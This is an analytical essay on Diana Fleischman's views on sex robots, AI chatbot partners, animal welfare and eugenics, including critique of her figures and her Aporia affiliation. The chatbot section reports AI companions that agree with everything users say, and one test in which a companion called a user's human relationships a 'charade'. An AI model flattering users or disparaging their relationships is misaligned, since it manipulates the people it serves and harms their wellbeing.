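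Danaher ended by asking whether ethical objectors to sex robots underestimate the constraints of our evolved psychology. They may, if they expect lonely men to stop wanting sex once they hear why robots are degrading. But Fleischman had told Radtke in 2011 that people are wrong to think that anything biological is fixed. An evolved desire can be hard to change without determining what a man does about it, and many men already live with wanting more sex than they have without harming anyone.

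### "Existential risk"

In November 2020 the *Daily Star*, a British tabloid, published a report with a much darker message, *Sex robots 'evolving faster than we can keep up with'* (Rivers, 2020). It quoted Fleischman as saying that the machines were evolving "much faster than our minds can evolve to contend with them" and calling AI dolls an "existential risk". Because the newspaper quoted her directly, the words are probably hers, but there is no independent confirmation and it is unclear what she meant. The University of Portsmouth's record of the coverage describes her analysis as concerning the potentially dangerous role of sex dolls in people's understanding of empathy.

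The first phrase expresses a standard idea in evolutionary psychology. Human minds evolved when anything that looked and acted like a lover really was one. Natural selection takes many generations to change them, but engineers can improve a machine in a year, so people will meet convincing robots before their minds have adapted to them.

The second is a much larger claim if she used the phrase as effective altruists do, to mean something that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Sex robots could do this only indirectly, for example by leading people to stop having children. Even then, those who still preferred human partners would have most of the children, and any heritable part of that preference would spread. She may have meant the phrase more loosely. Either way, the report can be consistent with her earlier case for robots as a treatment, because robots could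 make a few men less dangerous and still do harm when millions of people use them.

She continued to discuss behaviourism and technology. The description of The Feedback Loop's *FBL14* (2021) lists among her topics people's evolutionary relationship with technology and the use of Skinner boxes to train oneself into better habits. A Skinner box is a chamber in which an animal earns food by doing what the experimenter wants. Her later conversation with Louise Perry was at least partly about sex between humans. Prospect mentions a debate about why couples might experiment with choking, but nothing about robots.

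### Chatbot partners

Fleischman does not seem to have commented publicly on chatbot partners since 2024, although such partners have become much more common than the robots she wrote about. In a 2025 survey by the Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University, 19 per cent of respondents had chatted with an AI designed for romance. Nearly 10 per cent reported sexual activity while doing so, according to The Washington Times (2025).

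Chatbots have no bodies, so their use cannot test what Fleischman expected from machines that people can touch, but it can give some idea of who wants an artificial partner and what for. More than 1.6 million people searched online for "AI girlfriend" in 2024, according to The Washington Times, so there is at least some interest of the kind her first argument predicts. But people may have searched out of curiosity, and the figure does not show that the demands of courtship drove anyone to it.

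Women have taken to chatbots too. Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024) described a growing number of women who found a chatbot's imitation of empathy more dependable than the support of many human partners. Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed a Reddit community devoted to such relationships. Perkins' *Are AI relationships misunderstood?* told the story of Hanna Storm, who was testing AI systems for work and wanted music recommendations. Nearly three years later, she was still in a relationship with the character she had created.

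So Danaher's question about women was a good one. The evolutionary premise may still hold, because he and Fleischman had also talked about Mills & Boon romances, and an attentive chatbot has more in common with a romantic novel than with a sex doll. Men and women could both turn to machines but, on average, want different things from them. The evidence does not support a forecast in which men leave for machines and women merely adjust to their absence.

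The evidence on whether artificial partners embolden men is still thin. *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse* describes tests of companion apps with invented male users. In one test, the companion ended up calling the user's human relationships a "charade". This is a good reason to criticise the app, but the tests could not show how real men treat women afterwards. Deseret News (2025) quoted the Wheatley researchers comparing AI relationships with pornography, but they presented the comparison as something they expected further research to show.

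Fleischman's idea that partners constantly train each other may be more useful here than her predictions about robots. A human partner gets bored, hurt or annoyed, and these reactions teach the other person what living together requires. An AI companion that is pleased with everything rewards selfishness as much as kindness, so it doesn't teach the user to prefer one over the other. In *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (Axios, 2026), Alex Cardinell, the head of the companion company Nomi.AI, said that this tendency to agree with the user is the hardest problem in his field. But one user, Kay, said that her AI husband was generally agreeable but would tell her no.

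People may also change their behaviour for a companion that requires nothing of them. A woman called Emily told Deseret News that with her chatbot, Manley, she never complained, spoke softly and was less assertive than usual, because she did not want to hurt his feelings. She laughed at this herself. This is a single case, but many people would be sorry to see her behave the same way with a human boyfriend.

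## Effective altruism, animal suffering and the eugenics dispute

Fleischman's views on animals and heredity draw as much on utilitarianism as on evolutionary psychology. When she and Geoffrey Miller were interviewed at the New York rationality meetup, she said her morality came from her own experience of pleasure and pain, which she extended to others through reasoning and calculation. She joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and served on the board of the Sentience Institute.

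Fleischman did not at first share effective altruists' interest in the far future. At her first conference, in 2014, she heard Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, talk about the trillions of people who might one day live, and she didn't like it. Then she did an exercise in which she looked into someone's eyes and imagined them as a person she loved, as a very poor person on the other side of the world, and as someone in the far future who would like to exist. After that she advocated work on existential risk. She therefore knew what effective altruists mean by "existential risk" when the *Daily Star* quoted her on sex robots.

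### Which animals to eat

A sentientist cares whether a creature can suffer, and being an animal doesn't matter in itself. Fleischman was a vegan in 2011, but from 2013 she argued that vegans could eat mussels and oysters. Bivalves have a simple nervous system and nothing like a brain, so they probably can't suffer, and they contain vitamin B12 and zinc, which a vegan diet can lack. By 2018 she was calling herself an ex-vegan. She also ate eggs and gave money to a vegetarian charity to offset the harm. In 2021 she said the vegan community had disillusioned her, and she criticised vegans for thinking that all animals matter equally.

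Her eating eggs is surprising, because she had said in The Irish Times' *A new way of thinking about animal welfare* (2017) that a vegetarian who eats eggs every day could cause much more suffering than someone whose only meat is beef. Her donation may have prevented more suffering than the eggs caused, but by utilitarian standards, donating and not eating the eggs would have been better still.

Her best-known example is that about 200 chickens make as much meat as one cow. If only deaths count, chicken is about 200 times worse than beef. A utilitarian also needs to know how long the animals live, how bad their days are, and how much a chicken feels compared with a cow. The cow in her example lives around 18 months, or about 550 days. Chickens bred for meat usually live about six weeks, so 200 of them live about 8,400 days in total, roughly 15 times as many as the cow. If every day is equally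 bad for every animal, chicken causes about 15 times as much suffering as beef. Beef would be worse only if the cow suffered more than about 15 times as much as a chicken on an average day.

That seems unlikely. The cow lived outside with other cows, and Fleischman said some would argue that most of its days were good, whereas most meat chickens live in crowded sheds. So her conclusion probably holds unless chickens feel very little, though she admitted that nobody can fully know how the two compare. But she considered only the animals people eat. Cattle produce much more greenhouse gas than chickens for the same amount of meat, and a utilitarian has to count the harm those emissions do to people and wild animals.

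She was less sure about eggs and bacon. Producing eggs kills 12 times as many animals per calorie as producing pork, so she would probably choose the bacon. But the case for bacon over eggs is much weaker than the case for beef. Many of the chickens killed are male chicks that farmers kill soon after they hatch, so they don't suffer for long, while pigs endure months of boredom and often castration without anaesthetic.

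Fleischman doubted that the world would ever become vegetarian. She thought she could prevent more suffering by persuading five people to give up chicken and fish than by persuading one to become a vegetarian. Her greatest hope was meat grown from cells. In 2017 producers still grew the cells in a medium derived from animals, so she considered cultured meat worse than plant food. Disgust can turn people against meat when they see how farmers and slaughterhouses produce it, but it can also put them off an unfamiliar replacement. She expected disgust at cultured meat to fade once it was cheap and people wanted to avoid others' moral judgement.

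### "You're probably a eugenicist"

Fleischman's writing on eugenics began with a dispute between philosophers. *Defending eugenics* (Anomaly, 2018) defined eugenics as any attempt to use reproduction to produce people with traits that enable them to thrive. Activists called for Anomaly's dismissal, and the philosopher Robert Wilson criticised almost every premise of the paper. Fleischman joined the debate when she co-wrote *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?* (Veit et al., 2021) with Anomaly, Peter Singer and three others. They complained that bioethicists argue too much about whether to call a practice eugenics and too little about whether it is right. But they also argued about the label themselves, insisting that everyone who thinks prenatal testing justifiable is a eugenicist.

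Fleischman developed that claim in an essay of February 2023, the first in her newsletter. She had long held back a shorter version, and she published this one partly because people had accused the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the effective altruism movement of eugenics. A couple of effective altruists encouraged her to cross-post it to the Effective Altruism Forum. Fleischman (2023), in *You're probably a eugenicist*, argued roughly as follows:

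1. Eugenics means trying to improve the heritable traits of future people. Private couples can do it as well as states, and it need not involve force.
2. Most people approve of something that fits this definition, such as laws against incest, prenatal tests, or sperm banks that screen their donors.
3. Most people therefore approve of some eugenics.
4. The word is worth keeping, because critics will use it against these practices anyway.

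She has good evidence that people care about heredity. Arizona lets first cousins marry if they are infertile or over 65, an exception that makes sense only if the law is meant to prevent births. She also describes the case of Wendy and Janet Norman, who bought sperm from a bank that had promised a mentally healthy donor working on a PhD. The donor had hidden a history of schizophrenia and a prison sentence for burglary. She argues that anyone who thinks the couple had a right to complain accepts that parents may select for heritable traits.

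The definition is more doubtful. *“Eugenics talk” and the language of bioethics* (Wilkinson, 2008) quotes a narrower one, "the attempt to improve the human gene pool", which excludes some of her best examples. One is Dor Yeshorim, a Jewish organisation that tests couples so that two carriers of a disease such as Tay-Sachs can avoid having children together. Tay-Sachs usually kills in childhood, and a child gets it only by inheriting the faulty gene from both parents.

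Suppose two carriers marry each other, two non-carriers marry each other, and each couple has four children. On average, one of the carriers' children will have the disease, two will be carriers and one will not have the gene. None of the other couple's children will have the gene, so the surviving children will have two copies between them. If testing leads each carrier to marry a non-carrier instead, no child will have the disease, but four of the eight will be carriers, so the next generation will have twice as many copies of the gene.

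Fleischman can still call this eugenics, because she counts preventing inherited illness as an improvement. But then the word covers practices with different aims and effects. Some of the scholars cited by Veit and colleagues define it even more broadly, to include any policy that predictably affects the gene pool, whatever its purpose. Free university tuition could then count as eugenics, and calling someone a eugenicist would convey very little about them.

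### The risk figures

Fleischman argues that people are inconsistent because disgust makes them condemn incest while they ignore equal or greater risks. She gives these figures:

| Parents | Risk to each child |
|---|---|
| Siblings | More than 40% (early death or severe impairment) |
| First cousins | 5–6% (a genetic disorder) |
| One with Huntington's disease | 50% |
| One with schizophrenia | 10% |
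| Both with schizophrenia | 40% |

The figure for Huntington's is right, since one faulty copy of the gene causes the disease and an affected parent usually has one faulty copy and one normal one. Her figures for schizophrenia are somewhat high. In a 2010 study of Danish hospital records, Irving Gottesman and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of children with one affected parent developed schizophrenia, as did 27 per cent of those with two.

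The figure for siblings is hard to reconcile with the one for cousins. If one of the siblings' parents carries a harmful recessive gene, the siblings' child has a 1 in 16 chance of inheriting two copies. If one of the cousins' shared grandparents carries it, the cousins' child has a 1 in 64 chance. The extra risk for siblings should therefore be about four times that for cousins. Fleischman says first cousins have about a 5 per cent risk, twice that of unrelated couples, so being related adds about 2.5 percentage points. For siblings it should add about 10, for a total of 12 or 13 per cent. The studies behind much higher estimates are small, and families whose incest comes to light often have other problems that harm children.

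A lower figure would strengthen her charge of inconsistency, because the risk from incest would be even further below the risk from Huntington's. It would also make it less likely that people oppose incest mainly because of the genetic risk to children. They may be at least as worried about abuse and damage to families.

Her essay opens with the case of Patrick Stübing, whom Germany imprisoned for a relationship with his sister. Fleischman writes that the European Court of Human Rights upheld Germany's incest law on eugenic grounds, over a dissent. In fact, the European judges were unanimous in 2012. The dissent came from a judge on Germany's Constitutional Court in 2008, and the German court had upheld the law partly to protect families and sexual self-determination.

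### Arguments about the word

The political writer Richard Hanania agreed with much of the essay's substance but thought it foolish to defend the word "eugenics". If a man calls someone's disabled son an idiot, he said, it is no use telling the father that the word began as a clinical term. Hanania argued that "eugenics" is now an insult too, so people who favour embryo selection should talk about health and individual choice.

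Fleischman had anticipated this objection. She argued that a new name achieves nothing because critics bring the old word back whenever someone proposes another. On the Forum, she imagined a bioethicist who wants the government to subsidise embryo screening for depression. If he calls it "epilogenics", his critic will reply that it is still eugenics, but if he agrees and adds that genetic counselling is eugenics too, the critic has to find an actual argument. One of her co-authors on the 2021 paper similarly told Hanania that people who give up a word whenever opponents misuse it will end up trapped in their opponents' moral framework.

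Fleischman cited as a precedent the word "euthanasia", which the Nazis used for the murder of disabled people and bioethicists now use for ending the lives of patients who are suffering greatly. That word has been only partly rehabilitated, since many campaigners for legalisation prefer to say "assisted dying". Her approach seems better suited to a discussion among people willing to examine a definition, though Hanania's advice seems better for winning votes.

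Commenters on the Forum objected that she had used the word too broadly. One wrote that most people do not endorse communism merely because they share some of its values. Another compared her to a supporter of taxation who hears that taxation is theft and proudly declares that everyone is a thief. Fleischman replied that "communist" no longer ends conversations the way "eugenicist" does, and that she had written the essay to provoke readers into noticing this.

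Fleischman accused her opponents of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone defends a modest claim and then treats it as proof of a bolder one. She wrote that everyone agrees states should not murder or forcibly sterilise people, but critics use this agreement to condemn even the study of desirable traits. One commenter feared that the essay could be used to make the same kind of argument in favour of eugenics. The essay starts with siblings and moves on to people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, without stating what anyone should do about them.

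Fleischman replied that she endorsed only discussing interventions and personally opposed government interference with people who want children. Her reply was more cautious than the essay, in which she regrets that governments rarely use free or incentivised contraception and suggests that Germany could have paid Stübing to have a vasectomy.

### Disability and selection

Many critics think eugenics has a more fundamental problem than coercion. In *Looking into the shadow* (2018), Cavaliere describes scholars who think the main wrong of eugenics is its discriminatory attitudes and its effects on vulnerable groups. The related expressivist objection is that testing to avoid having a disabled child expresses contempt for disabled people.

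Fleischman replies with a reversal test. If it is wrong to have fewer disabled people because society becomes less kind to those who remain, then pregnant women should drink alcohol so that more disabled children are born. They obviously shouldn't, so a fall in the number of disabled people can't be wrong in itself. But this does not fully answer the expressivist, who objects to what parents express by choosing. A woman who stops drinking protects the child she is going to have, whereas a woman who selects an embryo decides which child to have. Veit and colleagues call the two choices morally analogous, but the expressivist can reasonably ask for an argument.

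She also points to Israel, where prenatal testing is common and largely uncontroversial and the sociologist Aviad Raz found support for disabled people after birth. This shows that testing and care can coexist. It is weaker evidence against a slippery slope to abuse, because her own list of historical eugenicists includes the North Carolina board that coerced thousands of Black women into sterilisation in a democracy.

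### Who should have children

On the Forum, Fleischman defended Project Prevention, an American organisation that pays drug users $300 to use long-term contraception or be sterilised. She argued that the sum is enough to nudge a woman who already doesn't want children but too small to sway one who does, and that most clients choose reversible methods. A commenter objected that the organisation's founder had compared these women to dogs having litters, and that neglected children need reliable parents whatever their genes.

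Her argument about the $300 is more convincing for reversible contraception than for sterilisation. A woman desperate for drugs may want $300 today more than she wants to have children in five years. If she changes her mind, she can have an implant removed but may not be able to reverse a sterilisation. In November 2025 Fleischman debated the demographer Lyman Stone about encouraging sterilisation and long-term contraception.

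In 2023 Fleischman said she also encouraged responsible, smart and conscientious people to become parents because their children would make the future better. That year, at the Natal Conference in Austin, Texas, a meeting for people worried about falling birth rates, she argued that people with mental illness tend to marry one another and pass on their genes. She makes the same point in her essay and adds that their children may have several disorders at once.

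For a utilitarian, the value of preventing such a birth depends largely on what happens instead. One Forum commenter thought that most people are glad to be alive, including many with painful mental illnesses. If so, preventing the birth of someone with bipolar disorder may reduce total happiness, unless the parents have a happier child instead. Embryo selection avoids much of this difficulty because the parents still have a child.

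Fleischman strongly supports polygenic screening, which adds up the small effects of many genes to estimate an embryo's chances of developing a disease or trait. According to the historian Emily Klancher Merchant, Fleischman has claimed that selecting an embryo for its predicted educational attainment is no different from selecting it for its number of chromosomes. The two may be alike in principle, since in both cases parents choose between embryos by their genes, but an extra chromosome usually has large and well-known effects, while a polygenic score poorly predicts how long a particular child will stay in school.

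### The Aporia podcast

In October 2024 HOPE not hate, a British group that campaigns against the far right, published an undercover investigation of the company behind Aporia, whose podcast Fleischman had hosted since 2023. The group's reporter had posed as a wealthy investor for six months. According to *Race Science Inc*, Aporia belonged to the Human Diversity Foundation, a company that had taken over the operations of the Pioneer Fund, an old funder of research meant to show that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The American businessman Andrew Conru had given the company $1.3 million. He cut ties with it when the investigators contacted him, saying that it seemed to have strayed from its original aim of promoting non-partisan research.

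The report's only sentence about Fleischman mentions her part-time job as podcast host and her essay "You're probably a eugenicist", which Aporia also published. It does not accuse her of attending the company's private meetings or knowing who funded it. Matthew Frost, Aporia's founder, told the reporter that he was using well-known podcast guests to gain "legitimacy by association", and suggested that some of them did not know the magazine's real agenda.

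As a regular host, Fleischman had more opportunity than a guest to learn the magazine's editorial positions, much of which were public. Aporia had published articles on race and IQ, and in May 2024 the white nationalist Jared Taylor said on its podcast that Black and white people could not live together peacefully. Bo Winegard, Aporia's executive editor, conducted that interview, not Fleischman.

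Taylor's views and the magazine's articles are not evidence of what Fleischman believes. In her essay, she condemned the Nazi murders and wrote that thinking about the genes of future generations does not require reviving theories of a master race. She told a Forum commenter that she was not trying to rehabilitate murder, forced sterilisation or Nazis. These statements answer the charge that she supports such things, but they don't explain why she chose to work for Aporia. It is unclear whether she has responded to the investigation.

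The report reached effective altruists through *Diana Fleischman, Author of Much-Discussed Forum Piece Defending Eugenics* (Mathers, 2024), a Forum post of 22 October. David Mathers wanted to warn readers because he thought Aporia pretended to be more moderate about race than it was. He probably agreed with much of Fleischman's essay, and he wrote that he was not saying she was definitely a white nationalist. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that the Aporia article was the essay Forum users had already discussed, so they should not count it against her twice. Mathers corrected his post but added that the article was not her only connection with the magazine.
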